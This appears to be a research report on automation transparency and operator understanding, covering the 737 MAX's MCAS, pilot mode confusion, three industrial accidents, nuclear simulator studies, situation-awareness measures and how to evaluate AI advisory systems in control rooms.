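The pilots in these experiments knew that the modes existed, but pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX flew with an automatic function that their manual did not mention. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, a report for the American nuclear industry, trace this omission to Boeing's wish to make the new airplane feel like earlier 737s. The MAX had larger engines, mounted further forward and higher on the wing, which made it easier to raise the nose too far and risk a stall. Boeing therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). If a sensor showed too steep an angle during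 manual flight, this software moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down.

Faulty readings from these sensors triggered MCAS on Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019. Both airplanes crashed, killing 346 people. (Skraaning and colleagues give the figure as 364, apparently a misprint.) The pilots were supposed to counter a malfunction by trimming the stabiliser by hand, but nothing in the cockpit indicated that MCAS was active or what it was meant to do.

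Boeing had considered a light to show that MCAS had failed, but not one to show that it was operating. After coming to regard MCAS as part of another system, the company combined this warning with that system's failure indicator. According to internal minutes, presenting MCAS as a new function might lead to more certification work and training. Boeing then asked the US Federal Aviation Administration to agree to leave MCAS out of the manual and the training material, and the agency agreed.

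This goes beyond mode confusion, because pilots cannot mistake the state of a system they have never heard of. They also have no reason to look for it when the nose keeps dropping. But the omission from the manual is only part of the explanation. By some accounts, Boeing told pilots about MCAS after the Lion Air crash, so the omission explains the second crash less well than the first. Skraaning and colleagues suggest that consistent readings from several sensors, better sensor maintenance and a cockpit that did not overload its pilots might have made even a hidden MCAS safe. They also cite electronic stability control in cars, which corrects skids without the driver having to understand it, as hidden automation that works well.

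The closest parallel to MCAS in an AI adviser is software that replaces a sensor reading with an estimate without notifying the operator. Designers may think this function too minor to put in a manual as long as it works. Boeing made a similar judgement about MCAS, which it presumed to be fail-safe.

### Remedies for mode confusion

Airlines first tried to reduce mode confusion with rules and training, while manufacturers and regulators worked on the cockpit itself. Rosenkrans lists typical industry advice, such as that pilots should check that they have the right knob before turning it, call out every mode change, and scan the mode labels regularly instead of only after making a selection. The advice is sensible, but it relies on pilots noticing the change and knowing what it means. A crew member on the 747 could read the label for the wrong mode aloud correctly and still expect the airplane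 to descend.

More training could address that, but airlines have limited time for it. Training managers told Woods and Sarter that they taught a basic set of modes and left pilots to learn the rest on the job. When training improved, economic pressure tended to lead to shorter courses rather than better-prepared pilots. Sarter and Woods had recommended continuing instruction for experienced pilots, with simulator practice in rare situations and in moving between modes. Ordinary flying is a poor substitute because, as their results show, pilots can go for years without meeting the cases they have misunderstood.

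Practice also works less well if pilots know what is coming. *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress* describes an experiment by Casner and colleagues, who gave 18 pilots three emergencies: a stall, a sudden change of wind near the ground, and an engine failure on take-off. The pilots responded more slowly and followed procedures less accurately when the emergency was a surprise. None of these emergencies was a mode change, but an airline that announces its mode exercises in advance could easily overestimate how well its pilots would handle an unexpected one.

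Boeing's displays drew a temporary green box around a mode label when it changed. In Boeing research cited by Rosenkrans, pilots still missed 30 to 40 per cent of these changes. He gives no figure for a display without the box, so it may still have helped a great deal. American certification rules that took effect in 2006, together with their guidance, called for more conspicuous signals of important mode changes, such as flashing the new label for about ten seconds. The guidance also suggested what some specialists call "bark before bite", a sound that warns pilots when the autopilot is approaching its limits so that they can take over before it disconnects itself.

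By 2008, a working group of American regulators and industry representatives saw major improvements in design, training and use, but said incident reports still showed crews having trouble with automation. In one report from 2007, a first officer cleaning the controls of a DC-9 with a wet wipe knocked the autopilot out of altitude hold and into a climb. Neither pilot noticed until an alert sounded, when the plane was about 250 feet above its assigned altitude. In another, turbulence from a preceding airplane put a 737-700's autopilot into a different mode during a turn, and the crew went about 70 degrees off course before air traffic control corrected them. Voluntary reports like these show that the problem persisted, but not whether it had become rarer.

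Boeing also proposed the more radical remedy of having fewer modes. A typical airliner had about 25, and the company presented a design with seven, labelled by what the airplane would do, such as "CLIMB" or "LEFT TURN". This would spare pilots from memorising many of the rules that Javaux found they forget. Rosenkrans describes the design but no trial comparing it with an existing cockpit, so how much confusion it would prevent remains uncertain.

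### From the cockpit to the control room

Some of these findings concern how people learn complicated systems, so they probably apply outside aviation too. Operators who use an adviser every day will probably master its routine functions but remain unsure of its rare states, as the pilots did. They may also look at an indicator and miss its significance. Woods and Sarter report similar patterns among doctors using computerised equipment in critical care, which makes the problem less likely to be unique to aviation. They add that managing automation tends to take more work when the situation is most demanding. An adviser that needs extra attention during a transient would have the same fault.

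The numbers from these pilot studies do not predict how many operators would misread an AI diagnosis. The 80 per cent of pilots who left out a step in aborting a take-off, for example, were answering a question about one throttle in one airplane.

The biggest difference from an autopilot is that an advisory display takes no action itself. Operators would therefore lack the clue pilots relied on most, an airplane behaving unexpectedly. They could still notice that the plant readings don't fit the display's diagnosis, but only by comparing the two themselves.

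Control room operators often have more time than pilots. A pilot aborting a take-off has seconds, whereas some plant transients develop over hours, long enough to send a field operator to look at a tank. The extra time helps only if something makes the crew suspicious. The crew whose airplane flew past its descent point had time to notice that their speed was falling, but they did not work out the cause until it had fallen by 90 knots.

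Plant crews are also larger than flight crews, so more people could catch an error, but a second observer helps most by looking at something different. Jarvis (2017), in *Concurrent pilot instrument monitoring in the automated multi-crew airline cockpit*, found that when the pilot flying looked less at the main flight instrument and more at the navigation display, the pilot assigned to monitor did the same. A supervisor and two operators who all turn to the advisory display could likewise all miss the same problem elsewhere. Control-room crews have more distinct jobs and separate panels, which may protect them, but only while they keep to those jobs.

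Procedures offer another safeguard. Pilots use checklists too, but nuclear crews follow written steps through most of an emergency, and many of those steps require them to check particular instruments regardless of the advisory software's output. An operator could therefore misunderstand the software completely and still take the right action. The protection is weaker when the software also recommends which procedure to open, as the Idaho prototype does, because a wrong diagnosis can then lead the crew to follow the wrong procedure.

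## Plant accidents and simulated emergencies

Written procedures protect a crew only if it understands the plant's condition well enough to choose the right one. In three well-documented accidents, all in control rooms without an AI adviser, the crew lacked that understanding. Each crew was wrong about, or did not know, the state of one important piece of equipment for more than two hours.

### Three Mile Island

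On 28 March 1979, pressure rose in the reactor cooling system at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island nuclear station in Pennsylvania. The rise opened a relief valve on top of the pressurizer, the tank that regulates this pressure. When the pressure fell again, the valve failed to close and coolant kept escaping through it.

The lamp in the control room showed only that a signal had gone out to close the valve, but the operators thought it meant the valve had closed. Nothing on the panel showed whether the valve had actually closed. According to the Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island*, the plant had installed the lamp after the same type of valve failure a year earlier.

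The crew had other evidence of a leak. A secondary account by BTW Media lists unusually hot drain pipes, rising radiation in the containment building, a filling sump and falling coolant pressure. But the water level in the pressurizer was rising, and operators had learned in training never to let the pressurizer fill completely, so they cut back the emergency water supply. When coolant boils, the pressurizer level no longer reliably shows how much water is left around the fuel. The Kemeny Commission found that the operators had never been specifically trained in the dangers of that condition. The leak ended after about two hours and twenty-two minutes, when the crew closed a second valve downstream.

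Other investigations blamed operator error. The Kemeny Commission agreed that the accident would have been relatively insignificant if the operators had left the emergency cooling on, but it did not accept operator error as the fundamental cause. A lamp wired to the valve itself would probably have exposed the leak within minutes, but it would not have corrected the operators' misunderstanding of the pressurizer, which might have misled them during another leak.

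### Fukushima Daiichi Unit 1

The operators of Fukushima Daiichi Unit 1 in Japan had no indicator lamp to misread. After the earthquake of 11 March 2011, the reactor shut down and an isolation condenser took over its cooling. An isolation condenser passes steam from the reactor through pipes in a tank of water, where it condenses and flows back to the reactor. Unit 1 had two condensers, each with four valves. *Accident response at TEPCO's Fukushima Dai-ichi NPS*, a chapter of the Japanese government inquiry's interim report, reconstructs how the crew operated the condensers.

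Both condensers started automatically at about 14:52. They cooled the reactor faster than the rules allowed, so the crew stopped them and used only one, opening and closing a single valve to keep the pressure steady. The crew had done this three times when the tsunami flooded the power supplies at about 15:37. The panel went dark, and nobody could remember whether they had left the valve open or closed. Pressure records later suggested that it was closed.

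The other valves mattered more because a safety circuit closed them if it detected a broken pipe or lost its own power. The flood therefore set off a closing sequence that shut them partly or completely. Science Council of Japan (2017) likewise estimates that they were almost fully closed and that the condenser did not work from then on. This was an automation surprise like those pilots reported, except that the crew had no indication that anything had changed.

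No one on the shift thought of the safety circuit, and neither did the site superintendent or the staff of the emergency centres at the plant and in Tokyo. The superintendent expected the condenser to be working but knew he couldn't be sure, so at about 16:45 he reported the worst case to the authorities. The crew had just found that one water-level gauge had become readable. Because of this, he withdrew the report ten minutes later, although the level was falling. He submitted it again when the gauge went off scale.

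At about 17:15, engineers at the plant's emergency centre calculated that the water would drop to the top of the fuel within an hour. The inquiry argues that both centres could easily have concluded from this that the condenser was not cooling the reactor enough. It attributes their failure to do so to the confusion of an unimaginable situation and the amount of information arriving about six reactors. The control-room crew did suspect the condenser, because the level would not have fallen like that if it had been working. They got a diesel fire pump ready and sent people to check the condenser's tank, but those people turned back when their radiation meter went off its scale.

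At about 18:18 some of the batteries apparently recovered, and two green lamps came on, showing that two of the valves were closed. The crew had left one of them open, so they quickly inferred that the safety circuit had shut it. They opened both valves and went outside to look for steam. They saw a little above the building, and soon none. They could not see the condenser's exhaust vents from where they stood.

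The crew then wrongly concluded, in their second mistaken explanation, that the condenser's tank was running out of water, which could cause its pipes to burst. They closed one of the valves again at about 18:25. They did not realise until around 21:30, after checking the procedures, that the tank could go several hours without a refill. They decided that two valves inside the containment were the more likely cause, and reopened the one they had closed. When the company inspected the tank in October, it was still about 65 per cent full.

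A correct diagnosis would probably not have saved the condenser, because the inner valves needed mains power to open and, in the inquiry's view, what the crew did with the outer valves made very little difference. With a correct diagnosis, the crew could have started looking for another source of water sooner, but they had little time. TEPCO, the company that ran the plant, calculated with a computer model that the water level had already fallen to the top of the fuel at 17:46.

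Experience with the condenser would also have helped, but nobody on the shift had ever operated it before that day. Some had heard from older colleagues that it roared and blew steam from the side of the building when it was working, but for more than two hours no one thought of going to look.

### Texas City

On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City were restarting a 52-metre-tall distillation tower, which separates light hydrocarbons from heavy ones. The display was working, but it showed the wrong liquid level. The tower's level transmitter covered only a 1.5-metre band near the bottom. The *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007), by the CSB, the American agency that investigates chemical accidents, compares the transmitter's readings with the actual level of liquid in the tower.

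| Time | Transmitter reading | Level this implied | Actual level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 5:00 a.m. | 99% | 2.7 m | 4 m |
| 11:16 a.m. | 93% | 2.6 m | 20 m |
| 11:50 a.m. | 88% | 2.6 m | 30 m |
| 12:42 p.m. | 80% | 2.4 m | 43 m |
| 1:04 p.m. | 78% | 2.4 m | 48 m |

After a miscommunication about where to send the liquid, the board operator had closed the valve that drained the bottom of the tower. Feed flowed in for more than three hours before any heavy liquid left. But the reading, though high, was falling slowly, as it might in a tower that was stabilizing.

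A second alarm, independent of the transmitter, should have sounded at 2.4 metres but never did. Staff had reported before the startup that the transmitter needed repair and that the sight glass, a window for checking the level directly, was too dirty to use. Supervisors put off the repair for lack of time. Technicians had begun testing the critical alarms the day before, but a supervisor stopped them because the unit was starting up.

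At 1:14 p.m. liquid spilled over the top of the tower and the pressure jumped. The board operator noticed that the alarm on the drum designed to catch such overflow was silent, and thought gas left in the tower had caused the jump. He kept trying to lower the pressure. The CSB timeline does not show him recognising the overfilling at any point. Six minutes after the jump, the escaping vapour exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180.

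His belief was a reasonable inference from a false level reading and two silent alarms. But feed was going in and almost nothing was coming out, which is hard to reconcile with a falling level. The CSB criticised the control display for not making this imbalance clear. The Idaho team's PRODIAG program looks for this kind of discrepancy. A similar adviser might have caught the error if the flow meters were accurate, but one that relied on the level transmitter would have repeated it.

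The operator was also in a poor position to work this out himself. He was probably tired, because the unit's operators had been on 12-hour shifts for at least 29 days in a row. The Institution of Chemical Engineers notes that when his supervisor left for a family emergency, he had to oversee the startup alone while monitoring other units.

### What accident reports leave out

All three accidents are famous because the crew did not recover in time. Other crews may have misread a similar lamp or gauge but noticed within a minute, and nobody would have written a report. Accident investigations can therefore explain how an error arose and why it lasted, but not how often crews make the same error and correct it.

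The histories of two of these plants suggest that many cases are missing. The relief valve at Three Mile Island had stuck open the year before without causing a comparable accident. At Texas City, most startups of the unit had produced high levels in the tower, and its vent stack had released flammable material in eight serious incidents. Neither BP nor the refinery's previous owner, Amoco, investigated them, so there is no record of what the operators believed or how they lowered the level.

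Investigators also know the outcome. The engineers' calculation at Fukushima stands out now because it proved right and important, but that afternoon it was one of many reports about six damaged reactors.

Simulators avoid some of this problem, because researchers can put many crews through the same fault and record those who cope as well as those who don't. The American nuclear regulator, the NRC, supported a large study of this kind with organisations from five countries. The study compared how crews performed in simulated accidents with the predictions of methods for estimating human error. An earlier study for the NRC looked more closely at how crews reasoned.

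### Thirty-eight simulated emergencies

In 1994, Roth and colleagues studied whether operators in an emergency need to understand what is happening or only to follow the procedures. Up to 11 crews at each of two American pressurised-water reactor plants went through two emergencies on training simulators as part of their regular retraining, which gave 38 cases to analyse. Crews normally had five people. Some were working shift crews, and others were made up of licensed staff with administrative jobs. The researchers videotaped the sessions and looked for crew actions that no procedure step had called for.

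One emergency was a leak from the high-pressure reactor coolant system into a low-pressure system used for cooling after shutdown. The low-pressure system's relief valve emptied into a tank inside the containment building. The tank burst, and the resulting radiation made the event look like an ordinary leak inside containment. At the first plant, the procedure then led crews to a step for finding and isolating the leak, but gave no instructions for doing so. The second plant had a relevant procedure, but the steps the crews were following did not always lead to it.

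An alarm on the low-pressure system sounded among many others shortly before the reactor tripped. At the first plant, five of the 11 crews noticed it and checked that system's instruments, and four of those five identified the problem early. The other six crews were unaware of the alarm. Four of them identified the problem only after an instructor, playing a field operator, telephoned with the answer or a strong clue. One worked it out by asking what could have filled the tank and then going through the alarm printout. The last crew never located it. In a real plant the delay would have mattered, because nobody could isolate the leak once the low-pressure pipe had burst.

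The groups are slightly less comparable than they seem, because the alarm appeared up to 30 seconds before the trip in some runs and less than 10 seconds before it in others. Some crews therefore had a better chance of seeing it.

The other emergency resembled Three Mile Island. The crews lost the water supply to the steam generators, which carry heat away from the reactor, and the procedure for restoring it required them to open the pressurizer's relief valve and close it again. The valve then leaked, although its indicator showed it as closed. The procedure did not help crews find this second fault. They would also expect pressure to fall as they cooled the plant, so they had to judge whether the cooling could account for the whole drop.

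Most crews found the leak, but two crews at the second plant at first attributed the symptoms to the cooling and so decided not to start emergency water injection. After the crews at that plant restored the water supply, the procedures sent them back to steps that would have cut it off again. Most recognised this and skipped those steps.

At the first plant, crews had to decide for themselves whether to start emergency injection, which would make up for the leak but could delay restoring the water supply. The only guidance was a caution that they might need to start it if conditions got worse. Most did not realise that the choice was theirs, and let conditions deteriorate to the point where the instructions were explicit.

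In each version of the emergencies, at least one crew, or roughly one in ten, had trouble identifying and handling the problem. That figure does not apply to ordinary emergencies, since the researchers chose events that the procedures did not fully cover. It may also understate the difficulty, because the crews were in a training session and knew that something would go wrong. The analysis relied on what people said aloud, so a silent observation counted as a missed one. Still, the study showed that the procedures were not enough in these events, and that the crews who coped did so by reasoning about how the plant's systems were connected.

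### Stress, time pressure and the first explanation

Psychologists generally hold that stress narrows attention, so that a stressed person concentrates on whatever seems most urgent and notices less of everything else. Time pressure makes people consider fewer possibilities and settle on one sooner. Much of the evidence comes from laboratory tasks that are simpler and far less frightening than a plant accident, so the direction of these effects is better established than their size in a control room.

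The accidents are consistent with this account but are weak evidence for it. Nobody measured the operators' stress, and there was no calmer crew to compare them with. The Fukushima crew would have had trouble locating the fault even if calm, because the lamps were off. At Texas City, fatigue, a faulty transmitter and an absent supervisor are competing explanations. The simulator study does not isolate stress either, since every crew faced a demanding event and the researchers did not vary the time available. They also did not record heart rates, although some later experiments with AI advice did. A better comparison is the experiment in which pilots handled surprise emergencies more slowly and less accurately than expected ones, though surprise is not the same as stress.

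There is slightly more direct evidence that crews think less about the plant when they are busy. In an earlier, smaller exercise, Roth and colleagues compared human crews with an AI program that simulated an operator's reasoning. The program detected disturbances sooner and followed up their implications more thoroughly. The crews reasoned about the plant mainly when the procedures left them time. This evidence is weak at best, because each crew was a pair of training instructors and only one crew faced each event.

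Fixation means holding on to a first explanation after the evidence contradicts it. According to Roth and colleagues, this could happen because people use their current explanation to decide what to look for next, so they tend to check for things that would confirm it. A new symptom that doesn't fit should prompt them to reconsider, but it may not if they can find a way to make the explanation fit, for example by attributing a leak's symptoms to cooling.

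In the first version of the leak into the low-pressure system, five of the 11 crews started with a relatively implausible explanation. Three of them later found a better one, each time suggested by someone other than the person who had proposed the first. Roth and colleagues note that this agrees with the argument, made by the psychologist James Reason and others, that a newcomer is more likely to correct a wrong diagnosis than the person who made it. Three crews is a very small sample, but an operator who doubts the supervisor's explanation should probably say so.

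Operators can persist in a mistake without being fixated. The Three Mile Island crew comes closest to fixation, because they had several signs of a leak and went on treating the valve as closed. The Texas City operator also kept to his view of the level, but the instruments he had for checking it supported that view. The Fukushima crew changed their minds twice in about three hours, the first time for the worse. Encouraging operators to question their first idea would most help a crew like the one at Three Mile Island. The Texas City operator and the Fukushima crew mainly needed better information.

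An AI adviser could help as a newcomer might, by proposing a cause that nobody in the room has considered. It could also supply the first explanation, since it is built to reach a diagnosis before the crew does. If that diagnosis is wrong, the operators might look mainly for readings that confirm it.

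## How simulator studies test what operators understand

Researchers use simulators to find out how often a wrong AI diagnosis becomes a crew's first explanation, because no plant will cause a real leak for a study. They can put several crews through the same fault, pause it halfway and ask each operator what is happening. They need to ask as well as watch, because a crew can take the right action by following a procedure without understanding either the plant or the software.

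### Building the experiment

A full-scope simulator reproduces a control room, physically or on screens, and runs it from a model of the whole plant. A part-task simulator covers only some of the panels or jobs. Some researchers simplify further and invent a plant with a few tanks, pumps and valves that a newcomer can learn quickly. They could use such a plant to test whether people notice the word "estimated" beside a water level, but not whether an experienced operator would see that a diagnosis conflicts with the pressure trend, because that takes knowledge of a real reactor.

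Researchers also have to balance expertise against availability when they choose participants. Licensed crews know their plant, its procedures and each other, but plants can spare few of them. Former operators are easier to recruit, though they may have trained on a different reactor. Students are plentiful but know almost nothing about reactors.

*A Study of Control Room Staffing Levels for Advanced Reactors* (Hallbert, Sebok and Morisseau, 2000) gives a detailed example of a simulator experiment with licensed crews. Eight crews from the Loviisa nuclear power station in Finland each went through five simulated accidents. Four crews used the plant's own training simulator, set up to resemble a conventional control room. The other four used a simulator at the Halden laboratory in Norway that had computerised controls and imitated a newer type of reactor. In each group, two crews had four people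 and two had fewer.

One of the scripts begins with a routine repair. About ten minutes in, a faulty current measurement sets off an alarm on a pump that circulates the reactor's cooling water, and the pump trips. At about 37 minutes, soon after the crew has restarted the pump, a valve that feeds water to a steam generator jams open. Two more valves on the same line then jam partly open. No specific procedure covers this, so the crew has to work out how to stop the water before it gets into the steam pipes and damages the turbines. The simulator stops several times for questions, once shortly after the first valve jams.

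A simulator script sets the faults in advance, but crews respond to them differently and soon face different plant conditions. An AI adviser adds a second source of variation, because real software may change its diagnosis depending on what the crew has done. A mock-up like the Idaho team's can give every crew the same message at the same minute, but it can't show what mistakes the real software would make.

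Researchers also have to decide who sees which display. If different crews use different displays, the effects of the displays are hard to separate from differences between the crews, which can be large. After one of the simulated accidents at Loviisa, two crews of the same size on the same simulator scored 1 and 4 out of 5 for stabilising the plant. The comparison between old and new reactor types had a further weakness because the reactor type, the controls and the location all changed together.

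Having every crew use both displays keeps differences between crews from skewing the comparison. But a crew can't be surprised by the same fault twice, so researchers need two faults of similar difficulty. They usually have half the crews start with each display to even out the effect of practice. This works less well when the displays give advice, because a crew that notices a mistake in one system's advice may distrust the next system too, whatever its display looks like.

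### Students in place of operators

The NRC faced the shortage of operators when it set up its Human Performance Test Facility in 2012. *Systematic Human Performance Data Collection Using Nuclear Power Plant Simulator* (Hughes, D'Agostino and colleagues, 2023) reports that training simulators were rarely free, and that the few operators available would have produced expensive data of "limited quantitative value". The NRC bought simulator software for a generic reactor, and the University of Central Florida trained students to play reactor operators on simplified panels. The NRC planned to use students to find situations where people tend to make errors, then repeat the tests with operators or more realistic simulators.

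The panels and tasks could differ from a real plant's as long as the mental demands were comparable. Because the students lacked plant knowledge, the researchers chose three tasks that people can do by rule or practised skill: checking the state of a valve or indicator, watching a gauge and reporting changes, and operating a valve on instruction. An experimenter played the supervisor so that every participant had much the same experience. Crews with a real supervisor can reach a good outcome by many different routes, which makes them hard to compare.

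Hughes and colleagues then gave the same tasks to former operators from power stations and nuclear vessels (apparently 18 people, judging by the statistics). Both the students and the former operators rated gauge-watching as the most demanding task, and the researchers concluded that the two groups showed similar trends.

The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it sounds. In the former operators' sessions, gauge-watching took almost 25 minutes on average and each of the other jobs took less than five, so the ratings may partly reflect how long each job lasted. The former operators also did badly at gauge-watching, catching 48 per cent of the changes in one role and 33 per cent in the other. These figures are hard to reconcile with the researchers' remark that participants made relatively few errors in all three jobs. Even if students and operators agree on which job is hardest, they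 may miss different things.

Hughes, Reinerman-Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Operator Workload and Performance Between Digitized and Analog Simulated Environments*, tested former operators on a full-scope simulator with conventional panels and on a digital part-task simulator. They concluded that findings from digital simulators apply to conventional control rooms only under certain conditions. Watkins, Grasso and colleagues, in *Effects of Automation Level and Task Demands on Workload, Performance, and Trust*, compared automation that waits for the operator's approval with automation that goes ahead unless the operator objects. The second kind did not consistently reduce workload, and trust did not differ significantly between the two. The researchers recorded workload, trust, performance and physiological signals, but a participant could trust the automation and respond quickly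 without knowing what it was doing.

*Novices as models of expert operators*, a review of the facility's first three experiments, claims that students can stand in for experts to help identify safety concerns related to workload. That claim is reasonable, but it does not extend to mental models, because a person can find a gauge tiring to watch without knowing what it measures. Operators need their knowledge of the plant to recognize a wrong diagnosis from an AI adviser, so a student's acceptance of one tells us little about operators. Students could still help test whether people can learn an adviser's hidden states from a short course, if the plant is simple enough for them to learn as well.

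### Questions about the plant

The best-known test of situation awareness is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Endsley introduced in 1988. The researcher freezes the simulator at an unexpected moment, hides the displays and asks the operator what they have seen, what it means and what will happen next. The researcher then checks the answers against the simulator's records, so confidence alone does not raise an operator's score.

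Hallbert and colleagues used the Situation Awareness Control Room Inventory (SACRI), a questionnaire for nuclear control rooms. Each time the simulator was frozen, the operators turned away from the panels and answered 18 questions without talking to each other. Half the questions were about the reactor side of the plant and half were about the steam and turbine side. A third were about how a reading had changed over the last three minutes, a third about how it compared with normal, and a third about how it would change over the next three minutes. For a single reading, such as the pressurizer level, the operators chose from "increase", "same" and "decrease".

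SACRI uses signal detection theory because counting correct answers would reward guessing. An operator who always reports a change will catch every real change but be wrong about every reading that stayed steady. SACRI therefore compares the hit rate, which is the share of real changes that the operator reports, with the false-report rate, which is the share of steady readings that the operator says have changed.

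Suppose an operator answers questions about 50 readings that changed and 50 that did not. He reports 40 of the real changes, or 80 per cent, and wrongly reports 15 of the steady readings, or 30 per cent. A common measure of sensitivity, d′ (pronounced "d prime"), treats his evidence for a change as a quantity that varies from one reading to the next. It assumes that this evidence follows a bell curve for steady readings and another of the same width, further along the scale, for changed ones. The distance between the two peaks, in standard deviations, is

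*d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-report rate) = z(0.80) − z(0.30) = 0.84 − (−0.52) ≈ 1.37*

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. An operator who was guessing would score 0.

A more cautious operator might report a change only when he is sure. Suppose he misses half of the real changes and wrongly reports about 9 per cent of the steady readings as changes. His d′ is 1.34, almost the same as the first operator's. Sensitivity alone does not show how many changes he misses, so SACRI also scores bias, dividing the number of changes an operator reported by the number that occurred. The first operator reported 55 changes when there were 50, which gives 1.1, a slight tendency to see too much change.

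Hallbert and colleagues measured sensitivity with a related score, A′, which does not assume bell curves:

*A′ = 1 − ¼ × (false-report rate ÷ hit rate + miss rate ÷ correct "same" rate)*

For the first operator, this score is 1 − ¼ × (0.30 ÷ 0.80 + 0.20 ÷ 0.70), or about 0.83, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. A single questionnaire gives only a rough estimate of either score. If ten of its readings had changed, correctly identifying one more of them would raise the hit rate from 80 to 90 per cent and d′ from 1.37 to 1.81.

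SACRI counts a change reported in the wrong direction as a miss, so an operator who thinks a rising level is falling scores the same as one who thinks it is steady, though the first may do exactly the wrong thing. Its questions come at random from a long list, so operators cannot prepare for them, but many have nothing to do with the fault. To keep questions relevant, the Process Overview Measure, a later technique for process plants, has process experts choose the important readings for each scenario and judge how they changed, which makes its results depend on the experts' choices.

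Any test with hidden displays also relies on memory. An operator may not remember a pressure because he knows where to look for it. The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) leaves the displays visible and the plant running. The operator signals that he is ready for a question, and the researcher then times the answer. A quick, correct answer suggests that he knew the fact or where to find it. But the question distracts him from the transient and may point him to something he had overlooked. A busy operator may also put it off, so researchers could get the fewest answers when awareness is worst.

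With the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), operators rate themselves afterwards, so the simulation isn't interrupted. In the short form, they rate the demand on their attention, the supply of attention they had available and their understanding. The score is understanding minus the difference between demand and supply. On seven-point scales, an operator who rates understanding 6, demand 5 and supply 4 scores 6 − (5 − 4) = 5. The operator at Texas City might have rated his understanding highly while the tower filled, because his reading looked normal. SART measures how well people think they understand, which was a poor guide to actual understanding with the airline pilots too.

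In *A Dynamic Bayesian and Machine Learning Framework for Quantitative Evaluation and Prediction*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2026) object that SAGAT and SART cannot track changes in an operator's awareness. They also criticise both for relying on self-reports, which is a fair criticism only of SART. Their alternative uses simulator experiments and 212 reports of events at Chinese nuclear plants to model how factors such as training and stress affect awareness. Part of the model predicts SART scores with an average error of 13.8 per cent, but even a perfect prediction would give only the operators' own ratings of their awareness.

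### Eyes, explanations and actions

Eye tracking shows where an operator looked and for how long, without interrupting the operator. It is good at showing that an operator never looked at an indicator, but it cannot show how the operator interpreted it. For example, the nine Boeing 747 pilots looked at the label for the wrong mode and did nothing.

Prediction tasks, such as Sarter and Woods's questions about what the automation would do next, test the mental model more directly. If the question has a definite answer, a wrong prediction shows a gap in the operator's understanding. A correct prediction is harder to interpret because the operator may have remembered a rule that happens to work in that case.

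In a teach-back task, the operator explains the system as if to a new colleague, and the researcher compares the explanation with how the system works. This can reveal mistaken beliefs that nobody thought to ask about. However, the task favours people who are good at explaining, and it may pick up inert knowledge, which a person can recite but not apply, as happened with some trainee pilots.

A crew's actions matter most for safety, but they are only indirect evidence of what the crew understands. Hallbert and colleagues had a licensed shift supervisor from Loviisa review recordings and plant data to judge whether the crew made the required notifications, completed the critical tasks and brought the plant to a stable state. A crew can do all of this by following procedures without understanding the fault, and a crew that does understand it can still lose time because a valve takes ten minutes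 to close by hand. If a crew rejects wrong advice, the researcher still has to find out whether the crew saw the error or never looked at the adviser.

### What six crews can show

Suppose six crews each receive one piece of wrong advice in a simulator, and none of them follows it. That sounds reassuring. But let *p* be the share of all such crews that would follow the advice. If the crews act independently, the chance that all six reject it is (1 − *p*)⁶. The largest *p* that would still produce this result at least 5 per cent of the time satisfies

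*(1 − p)⁶ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/6) ≈ 0.39*

The experiment therefore does not rule out, at the usual one-sided 95 per cent confidence level, that as many as 39 per cent of crews would follow the advice. Researchers would need 29 crews in a row to reject the advice to bring that limit below 10 per cent, and 59 to bring it below 5 per cent.

Comparing two displays is also hard with so few crews. If three of six crews follow wrong advice on the old display and none of six do on the new one, the new display's apparent advantage could still be due to chance. If the displays made no difference and three of the 12 crews were going to follow the advice anyway, random assignment would put all three in the old display's group about 9 per cent of the time.

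Six crews of three operators do not provide 18 independent observations, because crew members talk to each other and one sceptic can change the minds of the other two. Giving each crew five pieces of wrong advice does not produce 30 independent tests either, because a crew that catches the first will be on guard for the rest. Researchers still learn more by asking each operator many questions than by recording a single decision per crew, as long as their analysis accounts for how answers from the same crew tend to be alike.

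These limits account only for chance variation. A result from six crews applies to similar crews who face the same fault on the same simulator and know they are in an experiment.

### Why one session is not enough

An operator may check everything an advisory system reports when first using it in an experiment, but check very little after six months of good advice. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, set out how to measure such changes. They found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials of algorithmic advice had dealt with them. Their work is mainly meant for medicine, and they tested their methods by calculation and simulation, but the reasoning applies to any advisory system that leaves the decision to a person.

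Each of the four effects is defined as a difference between groups on the same date. The invented figures below show the percentage of transients that crews diagnose correctly six months after an AI adviser was introduced.

| Crews' experience with the adviser | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|
| Never used it | 70% |
| Using it today for the first time | 80% |
| Used it in every session, including today | 72% |
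| Used it in every session until today, when researchers removed it | 62% |

The immediate effect is the gain from first use, 80 − 70 = 10 percentage points. The habituation effect is the change from regular use, 72 − 80 = −8 points. The sum of these two is the global effect, +2 points, which is the plant's net gain. The skilling effect is the change from past use when crews work without the adviser, 62 − 70 = −8 points, so these crews have become worse at diagnosing on their own.

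An experiment with one session for each crew can measure only the immediate effect, which in this example is five times the real gain. Over six months, crews also gain experience and the plant changes, so researchers need to compare the regular users with the group that starts late to separate those influences from the effects of using the adviser.

Even when a study records every outcome, average accuracy can hide a decline in the cases that matter most in a control room, those where the adviser is wrong. Suppose an adviser chooses between two diagnoses and is right 90 per cent of the time, and regular use makes crews 20 percentage points more likely to agree with it, whether it is right or wrong. Their overall accuracy rises by 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 20 = 16 points, but falls by 20 points in the cases where the adviser is wrong.

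Wang and Baiocchi propose a "stepped double wedge" experiment, in which some people always have the adviser, some never do, some get it at staggered dates, and the rest lose it at staggered dates. With five sessions, this design needs ten groups, more than the eight crews Hallbert and colleagues had. With only one crew per group, researchers could not tell how much crews vary.

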